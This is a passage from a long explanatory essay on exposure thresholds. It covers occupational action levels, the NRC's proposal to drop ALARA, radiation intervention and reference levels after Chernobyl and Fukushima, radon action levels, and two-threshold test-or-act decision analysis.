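| 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 7% |
| 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 84% |

Leidel and colleagues published slightly lower risks of 17%, 47%, 72% and 83% for the last four rows. For a *g* of 2, they gave a passing result of 0.115 of the limit, although their formula gives 0.10. These differences don't affect the conclusion. Measurement error hardly affects it either, because day-to-day variation is much larger. At a *g* of 2, measurement error accounts for only about 2% of the total variance of the logarithms.

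Half the limit meets the 5% target only if *g* is below about 1.22, and few workplaces have exposures that steady. Leidel and colleagues cited a compilation of 105 values of *g*, nearly all for dusts and other particles, in which the median was about 1.65 and fewer than 1% were below 1.20. In NIOSH's own data on gases and vapours, the median of 59 values was about 1.55. But most of these values measured differences between workers or within a single shift. Only six measured the day-to-day variation in one worker's exposure, which the calculation needs. Those six ranged from 1.22 to 2.30, and five of them were based on only three measurements each.

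The statistics therefore support an action level well below half the limit. At a *g* of 1.5, it would have to be about a quarter of the limit. Leidel and colleagues knew that very few jobs had a *g* below 1.22, and they considered matching each worker's action level to the variability of the job. They rejected the idea because they thought it would be an unreasonable burden for employers to take the many measurements needed to estimate each worker's *g*. Half the limit was a compromise between protection and cost, although they presented the risk curves as its main technical basis.

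This compromise can easily produce a false negative. On a job that exceeds the limit one day in ten, a single measurement will fall below half the limit about a third of the time if *g* is 1.5, and about 60% of the time if *g* is 2. The proposed rule required two low results in a row before monitoring could stop, which would reduce the 60% to about 37%.

In OSHA's favour, the target is strict. With a *g* of 1.5, a job that just meets it has a long-run average exposure of only 56% of the limit. For a substance that causes harm slowly, over years, that average may matter more than a few days of high exposure. The risks in the table assume that the employer knew nothing about the job before measuring, but an employer who uses a small amount of solvent in a sealed machine has good reason to expect low exposures, which makes a low result more convincing.

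However, the calculation covers only random variation around a stable average. Leidel and colleagues warned that exposure could also rise when workers close the doors for the winter, ventilation deteriorates or the production process changes. The proposed rule required employers to reconsider exposures after a change in process or controls, but no one reports a gradual change such as a fan slowly clogging with dust.

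Later methods require more evidence. The British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Testing Compliance with OELs for Airborne Substances* (2022) describes NIOSH's 1977 handbook on the subject as pioneering, but adds that it and its successors soon became out of date as understanding of exposure improved. The society also notes that well-trained inspectors consider not only the numbers but also whether an employer has the hazard under control.

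### The American dispute over doses below the limit

An employer whose readings stay below every investigation level may still be able to reduce them cheaply. ICRP's 1977 system had a separate rule for this, which required operators to keep all exposures as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. This duty to reduce exposure continues below the limit and has no numerical stopping point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants and radioactive materials, has applied ALARA for about 50 years alongside annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

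In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the straight-line model of radiation risk behind it, and to consider fixed limits instead. Two months later, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, proposed keeping the 50 mSv limit for workers and abolishing all ALARA requirements below it. They also suggested considering a limit of 100 mSv in future, Nuclear Engineering International reports. They recommended a limit of 5 mSv for the public, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

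The Idaho researchers argued that studies have generally not found statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the studies may have been too small to detect harm. If 100 mSv raised a person's lifetime chance of cancer from 40% to 41%, researchers would have to follow about 38,000 exposed people and as many unexposed people for life to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups would also have to be alike in smoking, diet and everything else that affects cancer.

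They also pointed out that 58% of the workers monitored at American commercial reactors in 2022 had no measurable dose, and called the system "overly effective". But that figure could also result from an inexpensive rule that works well, because it doesn't show what the last dose reductions cost or what doses would have been without ALARA.

*Drawing the Line*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, takes a middle position. It would keep the straight-line model, because replacing it would cause disruption without settling the science. It would also keep the overall limit of 50 mSv but add three lower tiers. Doses below 1 mSv would be exempt from ALARA and other requirements. A threshold of 10 mSv would govern efforts to optimize public doses, and an "action limit" of 20 mSv would do the same for workers. The Energy Department already had a similar administrative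 control level of 20 mSv for workers at its own sites.

For workers, the institute's scheme resembles the systems described above, with one limit and a lower level that prompts a response. The change is much larger for the public, because the 50 mSv limit would apply to them as well as to workers, and today's public limit of 1 mSv would become the dose below which the rules do not apply. With no binding limit below 50 mSv, protection of the public would depend largely on what an operator had to do after exceeding the thresholds at 10 and 20 mSv.

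The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026. It decided that the evidence did not support a fixed dose below which radiation is safe and kept the straight-line model, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains. It also kept the main dose limits. But it would remove ALARA and rely on a "graded approach to dose management", in which duties such as training and dose measurement begin when expected doses exceed certain percentages of a limit. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), these requirements largely exist already. For example, the NRC already requires employers to monitor workers likely to receive more than a tenth of the annual limit.

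| | Worker limit, mSv a year | Public limit, mSv a year | What applies below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current NRC rules | 50 | 1 | ALARA, plus duties at set percentages |
| Idaho researchers | 50 | 5 | No ALARA duty |
| Breakthrough Institute | 50 | 50 | Thresholds at 10 (public) and 20 (workers); exemption below 1 |
| NRC proposal | 50 | 1 | Duties at set percentages, without ALARA |

Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh defending the change with a comparison to driving. If the speed limit is 55 miles per hour and another rule requires drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, he argues, nobody knows whether that means 50, 45 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, calls ALARA a fair idea but says that in practice it forced companies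 into ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is reasonable. A British government review similarly said that the UK's version of the rule sometimes worked as a ratchet.

Many American states require drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that reasonable, so the driving comparison helps Nieh less than it seems to. His complaint about uncertainty is stronger for reactor designers, who have to choose the thickness of a wall years before an inspector decides whether it was thick enough. They could plan much more easily for a duty that begins at a stated percentage of the limit.

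However, such a duty does not replace ALARA if it requires only more measurement. WTOP's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) describes how the proposal would tighten protective measures as doses approached the limit, so that nobody exceeded it. An employer could therefore let a worker's annual dose rise from 4 to 30 mSv and comply by monitoring more closely. Under the straight-line model the NRC has kept, the extra risk from that year's dose would be seven and a half times as high.

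Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, expects that companies would have less incentive to maintain the practices that now keep doses low. He also objects that parts of the proposal, particularly its revised standards for radioactive emissions, could allow higher doses in some cases while staying under the cap. Pappas (*How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, 2026) also reports that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The proposal would also create a process for extending the dose limit for some workers in planned circumstances.

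The NRC and the industry reply that doses would stay far below the limits anyway, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. This incentive is plausible at existing plants, which already have the equipment and habits built up under ALARA, and the NRC would not require current licence holders to change their programmes. It is less reassuring for new reactors, whose designers could save money on shielding before anyone has worked there.

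The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The public comment period on the NRC's proposal ended on 31 August 2026, and Texas Public Radio reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

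## Radiation levels that call for intervention

An investigation level is useful when an operator can fix the source of the radiation, for example by replacing a leaking seal. After a reactor accident, or in a house on ground that gives off radon, the radiation is already where people live and nobody can reduce it at the source. Authorities can reduce the dose only by changing what people do, for example by keeping them indoors or moving them away, or by altering the buildings and land around them. All of these measures have drawbacks and some are dangerous, so whoever sets the level that triggers them has to consider the harm done by the countermeasure as well as by the radiation.

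In its 1966 recommendations, ICRP used "dose limit" for planned exposures and "action level" for exposures from sources out of control. It left national authorities to set the action levels, and advised that countermeasures would generally be appropriate only if their social cost and risk were smaller than those of the exposure.

The Federal Radiation Council, whose ranges of daily intake had been poorly suited to fallout, set intervention levels for the United States in 1964 and 1965. Its 1964 Protective Action Guide for iodine-131 was a projected thyroid dose of 30 rads to an individual, or an average of 10 rads in a sample of young children. The projected dose is what people would receive if no protective action were taken. For iodine-131, a rad is about the same as a rem. Guides for strontium and caesium followed in 1965.

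The Council set the emergency guide for the thyroid at 20 times its annual guide of 1.5 rem for normal operations, although a child's thyroid is just as sensitive in an emergency. The Council reasoned that a measure such as withholding milk does harm of its own, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a fairly large dose. It also accepted action at a lower projected dose if an effective measure would do little harm, and at a higher one if only a drastic measure would work. EPA later took over this work and still publishes Protective Action Guides. It recommends evacuation or sheltering when the projected dose over four days is between 10 and 50 mSv.

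The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, warned against confusing dose limits with intervention levels. Its *Generic intervention levels for protecting the public* (1993) explains that controls on a working plant fall on the operator and hardly affect people living nearby, whereas protective measures after an accident restrict those people directly. Dose limits and intervention levels therefore have different bases, and any match between their values is a coincidence.

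### What went wrong after Chernobyl

ICRP's 1984 advice on accidents gave two levels for each countermeasure, which for evacuation were 50 and 500 mSv. Evacuation was not warranted below the lower level and was almost certain above the upper one. National authorities were to choose a value between the two for each site. EPA later used the same three zones for contaminated soil.

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 revealed gaps in this advice. Jensen (1992), in *Intervention Levels for Protective Measures in Nuclear Accidents*, recalls that officials did not know whether to compare the levels with the projected dose or with the dose a measure would prevent. They also did not know whether a level for food applied to each item or to the whole diet. ICRP had partly justified its numbers by referring to dose limits, which added to the confusion. Neighboring countries took contradictory measures, and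 IAEA concluded that in the most extreme cases some measures may have left people worse off.

ICRP responded with a simpler principle in its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), also known as Publication 60: an intervention must do more good than harm, and its form, scale and duration should make the net benefit as large as possible. ICRP advised against using dose limits to decide whether to intervene. The benefit of each measure is the averted dose, the part of the dose that the measure prevents. If the people in a village have already received 40 mSv and would receive another 5 mSv by staying, evacuation can avert at most 5 mSv. The 40 mSv they have already received may still be a reason for medical checks.

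Very high doses are an exception, because they cause burns, organ failure or death within days or weeks. The IAEA wanted authorities to prevent these injuries first, with whatever resources they had, and gave 0.5 gray to the whole body within two days as a dose to avoid. The gray measures absorbed energy, and for gamma rays over the whole body, 0.5 gray is about 500 mSv. Even at such doses, the IAEA allowed for rare cases in which moving someone, such as a patient on life support, would do more harm than the radiation.

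### The averted-dose rule

At lower doses the concern is mainly cancer, and the rule can be written as a comparison:

net benefit = (value of averting 1 Sv × averted dose) − cost and harm of the measure

The value in brackets is the amount that society will spend to avert one person-sievert, which is a dose of 1 Sv to one person or 1 mSv to each of a thousand people. The measure is justified if the net benefit is positive.

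**Illustration.** Suppose that housing people elsewhere costs $400 per person per month, and that averting one person-sievert is worth $40,000. The costs and benefits balance at

$400 / $40,000 = 0.01 Sv, or 10 mSv a month

If people in a village would receive 15 mSv a month, relocating them is worthwhile, because each month away costs $400 and avoiding the dose is valued at $600. At 5 mSv a month, avoiding the dose is valued at only $200, so relocation is not worthwhile.

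If transport to and from the temporary housing adds $800 per person, a one-month relocation costs $1,200 and has to avert 30 mSv to be worth starting. A six-month stay has to avert 80 mSv in total, or about 13 mSv a month, because the transport cost is spread over a longer time. People who are already away should stay away as long as each further month averts more than 10 mSv, since transport is no longer part of the decision. The IAEA recommended the same levels for temporary relocation, 30 mSv in a month to begin it and 10 mSv in a month to end it. The $800 is an assumption chosen to match those levels, but the IAEA also set two levels because starting a relocation is costly compared with continuing it.

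The result depends heavily on the monetary value placed on a person-sievert. The IAEA estimated that one person-sievert leads to the loss of about one year of healthy life, counting fatal cancers, other cancers and hereditary effects. It valued that year at the annual economic output per head of a rich country, which gave $20,000, and acknowledged the objection that this leaves out pain and grief. At that value, the break-even point in the illustration is 20 mSv a month. The Nordic radiation authorities recommended up to $100,000, which would lower the break-even point to 4 mSv a month.

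Wealth raises both the cost of housing and what people will pay for safety, so Jensen expected the ratio of the two to vary less between countries than either figure alone. The ratio can still change over time. The IAEA put the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, so $40,000 per person-sievert implies $800,000 per death avoided. American agencies now commonly use more than $10 million. At $10 million, avoiding one person-sievert is worth $500,000, and even if housing someone costs $2,000 a month, the break-even point falls to 4 mSv a month. The familiar figure of 10 mSv a month therefore depends on prices and valuations from around 1990.

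The same rule gives odd-looking results for food. Jensen calculated that Danes should stop drinking milk contaminated with caesium-137 at 5,000 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg), but stop eating beef only at 30,000, because discarding a kilogram of beef cost six times as much. A whole diet at these levels would deliver 33 mSv in a year. The Nordic countries had instead based their food levels on dose limits, which Jensen criticised as contrary to international policy. Japan took a similar approach after the Fukushima accident, and in 2012 it set a limit of 100 Bq/kg for radioactive caesium in most foods, a fiftieth of Jensen's level for vegetables.

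Neither calculation includes the effect on public trust. The IAEA excluded social disruption from its levels and assumed that a measure's psychological benefits and harms would cancel out, because its radiation experts were not competent to judge these factors. It left decision-makers to add them. A government could reasonably reject milk below 5,000 Bq/kg if parents would otherwise stop giving their children milk altogether.

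### Levels for sheltering, evacuation and relocation

ICRP applied the averted-dose rule to accidents in Publication 63 (1992). For most protective measures, it gave a level at which the measure is almost always justified. It expected the best level for a particular accident to be lower by a factor of up to 10. The table compares these levels with the earlier and later ones.

| Measure | ICRP 1984, projected dose | ICRP 1992, averted dose | IAEA 1993, averted dose |
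|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | 5–50 mSv | 5–50 mSv | 3 mSv in six hours |
| Evacuation | 50–500 mSv | 50–500 mSv | 10 mSv in a day |
| Relocation | 50–500 mSv in the first year | About 10 mSv a month; almost always justified at 1,000 mSv in total | Start at 30 mSv in a month, end at 10 |

ICRP's figures for sheltering stayed the same between 1984 and 1992, but they changed from projected doses to averted doses. After a few hours, a house may only halve the dose from a radioactive cloud, so the projected dose would have to be 10 mSv for sheltering to avert 5 mSv. In all three columns, evacuation has a higher level than sheltering because staying indoors for an afternoon does much less harm than leaving home in a hurry.

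IAEA proposed its figures as interim levels and later raised them. RadResponder's *Shelter & Evacuation*, a comparison of official guidance, lists IAEA's 2003 levels as 10 mSv for sheltering and 50 mSv for evacuation. The periods also became longer, up to two days for sheltering and a week for evacuation, so the later levels are not simply three and five times as lenient. At a steady dose rate over the whole week, 50 mSv would be slightly stricter than the earlier 10 mSv a day.

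Schieber, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Analysis of the criteria used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, examined the reasons behind some 25 of ICRP's values. They found that ICRP Publication 63 did not state the parameters behind its general levels for measures such as sheltering and evacuation. The relocation level has better support, because ICRP worked through an example and then compared the result with a lower and a higher dose rate. ICRP's radon advice suggested simple repairs to a house at about 1 mSv a month, so a higher level for making people leave home seemed reasonable. At 100 mSv a month, people who stayed would almost certainly suffer direct radiation injuries.

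A radiation meter can't measure an averted dose, so planners must convert the intervention level into a meter reading, called an operational intervention level. Jensen assumed that buildings and time spent indoors reduce a person's dose to a fifth of what it would be outdoors. An intervention level of 10 mSv a month then corresponds to 50 mSv a month outdoors, or about 70 microsieverts an hour (µSv/h).

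### From averted dose to remaining dose

Judging each measure separately can leave people with a large total dose. Suppose the ground around a village gives its residents 9 mSv a month. Relocation would not be justified under the 10 mSv level, yet if the rate stayed constant they would receive 108 mSv in a year, not counting any dose from contaminated food. Publication 60 told planners to check the total dose from all routes and to look urgently for further measures if it was unacceptably high, but the numbers in officials' plans were mostly for single measures.

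In Publication 82 (2000), on long-lasting exposure, ICRP based its advice on the total annual dose, including natural radiation. It considered intervention unlikely to be justifiable below about 10 mSv a year and almost always justifiable above 100 mSv. ICRP chose the lower figure partly because large populations live with natural doses of up to about 10 mSv a year and governments have rarely tried to reduce them. Their inaction is weak evidence that such doses are harmless, since a government may leave natural radiation alone because it is hard to reduce or because nobody has complained. ICRP thought the reasons for this inaction were probably diverse.

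Publication 103 (2007) extended the emphasis on total dose to accidents by introducing reference levels for the residual dose, the dose people still receive from the accident after all protective measures. For emergencies, ICRP recommends a reference level between 20 and 100 mSv, received at once or over a year. For long-term contamination and other existing exposures, the range is 1 to 20 mSv a year.

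Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009), in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, explain how planners should use reference levels. A planner who has chosen a reference level of 50 mSv first rejects any strategy that would leave people above it, then looks for the remaining strategy with the greatest net benefit, which might leave people with 15 mSv. The reference level is therefore the highest dose the plan may allow, and planners look for further reductions below it. In a real emergency, it becomes one benchmark for judging the response, and a dose above it does not by itself mean that the response has failed.

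The change made planners consider people exposed by several routes at once, and it stopped them from using averages that hid a small group with high doses. It also reduced the 25 or so values to a few bands. Cooper and colleagues, who were advising the British government, supported the aim but pointed out that some accidents and attacks expose people before anyone can respond, so no evacuation plan can keep those doses below 100 mSv. They suggested applying the reference level only to the part of the dose that a response can influence.

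Cooper and colleagues also worried that optimising the whole response could draw attention away from the few people at risk of severe injury. After 1990, European and British law had adopted ICRP's principles of justification and optimisation, but not its separate advice to prevent such injuries first. They recommended that any future revision of the British rules include this advice as an explicit third principle.

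The terminology added to the confusion. ICRP had already used "reference level" in a broader sense in 1977, and an earlier consultation draft of the new recommendations had called the 100 mSv figure for emergencies a "maximum constraint". Intervention levels also remained in use, because a residual dose is a forecast for the year, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a street needs a number to compare with today's reading. ICRP's draft of its detailed advice on emergencies included a section on the role of intervention levels directly after the one on setting reference levels. IAEA still includes operational intervention levels in a draft safety guide.

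### The 20 mSv decision at Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began on 11 March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami. By the next evening the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. On 22 April it added places farther away where residents might receive 20 mSv in the year after the accident, including the village of Iitate. The 20 mSv value was the lowest in ICRP's range for emergencies and the highest in its range for long-term exposure.

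Officials converted 20 mSv a year into an outdoor reading of 3.8 µSv/h. They assumed that people spend 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 indoors, where the dose rate is 40% of the outdoor rate:

3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 = about 20,000 µSv, or 20 mSv

The government also used 3.8 µSv/h, based on 20 mSv a year, as a provisional guide for school playgrounds, which caused an outcry. Many parents compared 20 mSv with the normal public limit of 1 mSv. It was also the average annual limit ICRP recommended for radiation workers. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation expert who advised the prime minister, resigned over its use for primary schools. In May the education ministry announced that it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school. ICRP had intended reference levels as a starting point for reducing doses, but parents understandably took the number as the dose the government considered safe for their children.

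By the averted-dose rule, 20 mSv a year was a very low level for making people leave home. It averages 1.7 mSv a month, a sixth of the relocation level in the illustration. Housing one person for a year at $400 a month would cost $4,800, while averting the dose would be worth at most $800. The actual benefit was smaller because people had already received some of the year's dose when the order came, six weeks after the accident. Moving them would break even only if averting a person-sievert were worth at least $240,000. Some recent valuations are that high, but housing also costs more than $400 a month now.

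The evidence of harm from evacuation is strongest for the sick and the very old. Around 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the Fukushima plant died during or soon after the first evacuation, some after long bus journeys without medical care. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) compared death rates at five nursing homes before and after the disaster. Mortality was about 2.7 times as high afterwards but varied widely between the homes, which suggests that the quality of care during and after the move greatly affected residents' survival.

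Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to indirect effects of the disaster, such as the strain of evacuation and interrupted medical care. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed fewer people there. Radiation policy did not cause all of the indirect deaths, since the total includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami. A United Nations scientific committee has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, perhaps partly because the evacuation reduced their doses.

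The early deaths among patients are evidence against unprepared evacuation, but weaker evidence against the 20 mSv level, which was adopted weeks later. In March the government did not know how much more radiation the reactors would release, and a decision based on the most likely dose could have been disastrous. The IAEA had warned in 1993 against relying on "most likely" estimates early in an accident. By late April officials had measurements and more time, so they were much better able to weigh the harm of moving people. They allowed a nursing home in Iitate to stay open while the rest of the village left, because moving endangered its residents more than the radiation did.

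In 2014 the government began to lift evacuation orders where the dose was no more than 20 mSv a year, decontamination had been carried out and local services were working. Its long-term goal was 1 mSv a year. Some residents and United Nations human rights experts objected that this pressured families to return to places with doses above the normal public limit. The IAEA's scheme had a large gap between the levels for leaving and returning, but Japan used the same number for both. After several years away, many people also had jobs and schools elsewhere, so returning had become disruptive too.

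### Radon, where one number does both jobs

Radon in homes is a hard case because the source is natural, the exposure lasts for decades and the householder usually pays for the countermeasure. The averted-dose rule gives a much lower level for radon than for relocation, because a fan and a pipe are cheap compared with a new home. If a $2,000 system reduces the radon in a house from 150 to 50 becquerels per cubic metre of air (Bq/m³), each resident avoids about 1.7 mSv a year by ICRP's 1993 conversion, under which 600 Bq/m³ gives about 10 mSv a year. For a family of three, that is worth $200 a year at $40,000 per person-sievert. Ignoring the electricity for the fan, the value of the avoided dose equals the price of the system after ten years.

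The starting concentration in this example is close to EPA's action level of 4 pCi/L (148 Bq/m³). Other bodies have chosen different numbers, as the table shows.

| Body | Level for homes, Bq/m³ | The same in pCi/L |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 148 | 4 |
| ICRP, 1993 | 200–600 | 5.4–16 |
| World Health Organization (WHO), 2009 | 100, or at most 300 where 100 is not achievable | 2.7, or at most 8.1 |
| ICRP, 2014 | 100–300 | 2.7–8.1 |

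ICRP lowered the top of its range from 600 to 300 Bq/m³ after it roughly doubled its estimate of the lung cancer risk from radon. ICRP and WHO give reference levels for national authorities to adapt, whereas EPA gives householders a single number. A home with 250 Bq/m³ would be well above EPA's action level but below the reference level of a country that had chosen 300. Its owner would still have a reason to reduce the radon if that could be done cheaply.

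EPA estimates that lifelong exposure to radon at 4 pCi/L causes lung cancer in about 7 in 1,000 people who have never smoked and 62 in 1,000 smokers. Even the lower figure is 70 times the one-in-10,000 cancer risk at the top of EPA's range for Superfund cleanups. ICRP recognized that an action level for radon can't depend on health alone. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP suggested that where countries need a firm national level, the best choice may be one that identifies a "significant, but not unmanageable" number of homes, so it did not expect every country to choose the same level.

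That reasoning applies to the decision to install a fan, but much less to the decision to test again, which costs little even if many homes need it. Since EPA uses 4 pCi/L for both, a house with a true annual average of 5 may get a result of 3.5 from a short test in mild weather, and its owner may never test again. Probably only the more cautious owners will follow EPA's softer advice for results between 2 and 4 pCi/L. A lower threshold for retesting would identify more of these homes without requiring any owner to install a fan.

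## When two thresholds are better than one

Like a homeowner with a high radon reading, a doctor who suspects a disease has to choose between testing further and acting at once. The test may be imperfect, and the treatment may harm healthy people. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, considered three options: withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. They derived the two probabilities of disease at which the best option changes.

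Their reasoning also applies to a contaminated garden, with danger in place of disease and an intervention, such as removing the soil, in place of treatment. The thresholds are probabilities, but they correspond to measurements because a higher reading usually makes danger more likely. The lower threshold corresponds to a screening level and the upper one to an action level.

### From one threshold to two

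Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and B the benefit of acting if it is. Like averted dose, B counts only the harm that acting would prevent. R is the cost of acting when there is no danger, for example by digging up a harmless garden. Compared with doing nothing, acting has an expected net benefit of

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × R

This is zero when *p* = R / (R + B), so without a test one should act above that probability. If B is 100 and R is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or 4.8%. It is low because failing to act on a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

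Now suppose that a test is available at a cost of C. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share it clears. Testing, and then acting only on a positive result, has an expected net benefit of

*p* × TPR × B − (1 − *p*) × FPR × R − C

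Testing becomes better than doing nothing when this rises above zero, at the "testing" threshold:

(FPR × R + C) / (FPR × R + TPR × B)

Acting at once becomes better than testing at the "test-treatment" threshold:

(TNR × R − C) / (TNR × R + FNR × B)

If the test costs 0.1 and is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless cases, the lower threshold is 0.6/90.5, or 0.7%, and the upper one is 4.4/14.5, or 30%. These replace the single threshold of 4.8% and leave a wide zone between them.

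Testing is best in that zone. If 20 of 1,000 gardens are dangerous, digging up all 1,000 gains 2,000 from the dangerous gardens and wastes 4,900 on the others, a net loss of 2,900. Testing them all costs 100. Testing finds 18 of the dangerous gardens, which is worth 1,800, and leads to 98 needless excavations, which cost 490. The net gain is 1,210.

Above 30%, a negative result no longer lowers the chance of danger enough to justify paying for the test. If the chance is 50%, a negative result reduces it only to 10%, still more than twice the 4.8% at which acting is worthwhile, so the owner would dig whatever the result. A National Academies report gives a medical example in which an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%. Many doctors would conclude that such a test is not worth doing for diagnosis.

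The philosopher Charles Peirce had used part of this calculation in 1884 to value tornado forecasts (Böttcher and Felder, 2025, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*). Peirce did not consider cases in which a tornado was so likely that people should take precautions without waiting for a forecast, so he had no equivalent of the upper threshold.

### When the middle zone disappears

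The value of information is how much seeing a test result before deciding improves the expected outcome. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is most valuable at the single threshold, where acting and not acting have the same expected outcome. In the example, a perfect test would be worth 4.76 there. An imperfect test is worth that amount multiplied by TPR − FPR, so the 90% accurate test is worth at most 0.8 × 4.76, or 3.81.

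A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth at most 0.95, so if it costs 1, it is not worth buying at any probability of danger. The formulas then put the threshold for testing at 4.8%, above the 4.7% threshold for acting without a test. This leaves no middle zone, so the single threshold of 4.8% applies again.

| Accuracy of the test | Most it can be worth | Middle zone if it costs 0.1 | Middle zone if it costs 1 |
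|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.81 | 0.7% to 30% | 1.7% to 24% |
| 60% | 0.95 | 3.4% to 6.7% | None |

In general, a middle zone exists only if

C < (TPR − FPR) × R × B / (R + B)

This condition matters most for the follow-up test. Suppose an agency uses the 90% accurate test that costs 0.1 to screen gardens that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous. A positive result raises that chance to about 16%. If the follow-up is a separate 90% accurate test that costs 1, 16% is inside its middle zone and the agency should use it. If the only follow-up is the 60% accurate test, even a negative result would leave the chance of danger at 11%, so the agency should act on the first result. A screening tier is worthwhile only if the follow-up test is informative and cheap enough.

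The order of the tests also affects the cost. Böttcher and Felder show that when action requires both tests to be positive, reversing their order does not change the value of the information if their errors are independent. But when the cheap test comes first, only 116 of 1,000 gardens need the expensive one, and testing costs a total of 216, compared with about 1,012 when the expensive test comes first.

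### A middle zone for radon

Lin, Gelman and colleagues (1998), in *Cost-benefit analysis of local decisions, with application to home radon measurement*, calculated a middle zone for American houses. They assumed that owners who knew their exact radon level would install a $2,000 system to reduce it if the level was above 4 pCi/L. Owners don't know the exact level, but the county, local geology and type of house typically predict it to within a factor of about 2.3. A year-long test costs $50.

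| Predicted radon, pCi/L | Share of houses | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 68% | Do nothing |
| 1.0 to 3.5 | 27% | Test for a year, then decide |
| Above 3.5 | 5% | Install the system without testing |

The upper boundary is lower than 4 pCi/L partly because a few houses have far more radon than predicted. Among houses with a predicted (median) level of 3.5 pCi/L, the average is about 5. The boundary is also lower because the family keeps breathing radon during the year-long test. By the formula of Lin and colleagues, that year's exposure costs the equivalent of about $165, more than three times the price of the test. A test lasting a few days is barely worthwhile in these houses.

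Price and Gelman (2004), in *Should you measure the radon concentration in your home?*, estimated that if every owner followed such a plan, it would cost $7.3 billion and save 84,000 lives over 30 years. If every owner instead took one short test and acted on a result above 4 pCi/L, as many do, it would cost $21 billion and save 55,000 lives.

The middle zone accounts for only part of this improvement, because Price and Gelman's plan also uses better measurements. People usually take short tests in the basement, where the radon concentration is often two or three times that of the floors above, so many people who relied on them would pay for systems they did not need. But the plan leaves some dangerous homes undiscovered in low-radon counties, which EPA's advice to test every home is meant to prevent.

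### The cost of waiting

Delay has a similar effect on other hazards. Let D be the harm done during the evaluation that prompt action would have prevented. Waiting for a test adds this harm when the danger is real and the test finds it, so the expected burden of testing rises from C to C + *p* × TPR × D. If D is 20 in the original example, the lower threshold rises only from 0.7% to 0.8%, but the upper one falls from 30% to 14%. A slow evaluation is therefore mainly a reason to act on strong suspicions without waiting for a test.

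It is also a reason for interim protection, a measure that reduces exposure until the results arrive. With a 10% chance of danger, the expected harm during the evaluation is 2, so a measure that halves this harm is worth taking if it costs less than 1. For example, an agency might fence off a vacant lot while a laboratory analyses the soil, since a fence costs much less than an excavation. At a 1% chance of danger, the same measure would be worth taking only if it cost less than 0.1, so interim protection makes most sense near the top of the middle zone.

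Delay can cost more than a test is worth. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical tests of a chemical's toxicity. The fast test takes a year and costs $5,000. The slow test takes five years and costs $5 million, but gives a more precise answer. In one scenario, 350 million people are exposed to a chemical that may be fatal and whose toxicity is very uncertain. The table shows the value of each test to a regulator who weighs health against the cost of controls.

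| | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result came at once | $9.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Cost of delay | $2.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Value after the delay | $7.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |

Without a test, this regulator would reduce exposure by 73%. Hagiwara and colleagues assume that a regulator who orders a test leaves exposure unchanged until the results are in, which is why the slow test does so badly. A regulator could instead impose the 73% reduction immediately and revise it later. If revising the controls cost nothing, the regulator could lose at most the price of the test.

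Hagiwara and colleagues also considered a regulator who acts only when 95% confident that the risk exceeds a target. This regulator cannot act on the existing evidence, so testing delays no action, and the slow test is worth $23.1 billion. In a scenario with less initial uncertainty, the slow test is better than the fast one because it settles the question in 53% of cases, compared with 9% for the fast test. Rules that require near-certainty before any action can thus make a long evaluation appear harmless, even though people remain exposed during it.

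EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* applied this framework to real methods. It compared ETAP, an assessment based on a five-day animal study, with the traditional process, which is based on a two-year rodent study. ETAP was preferable in most scenarios because decisions came sooner. EPA developed ETAP, but it also reports that the two kinds of study give similar values. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* compared five hypothetical tests and found that precision matters more when a decision depends on small differences in risk.

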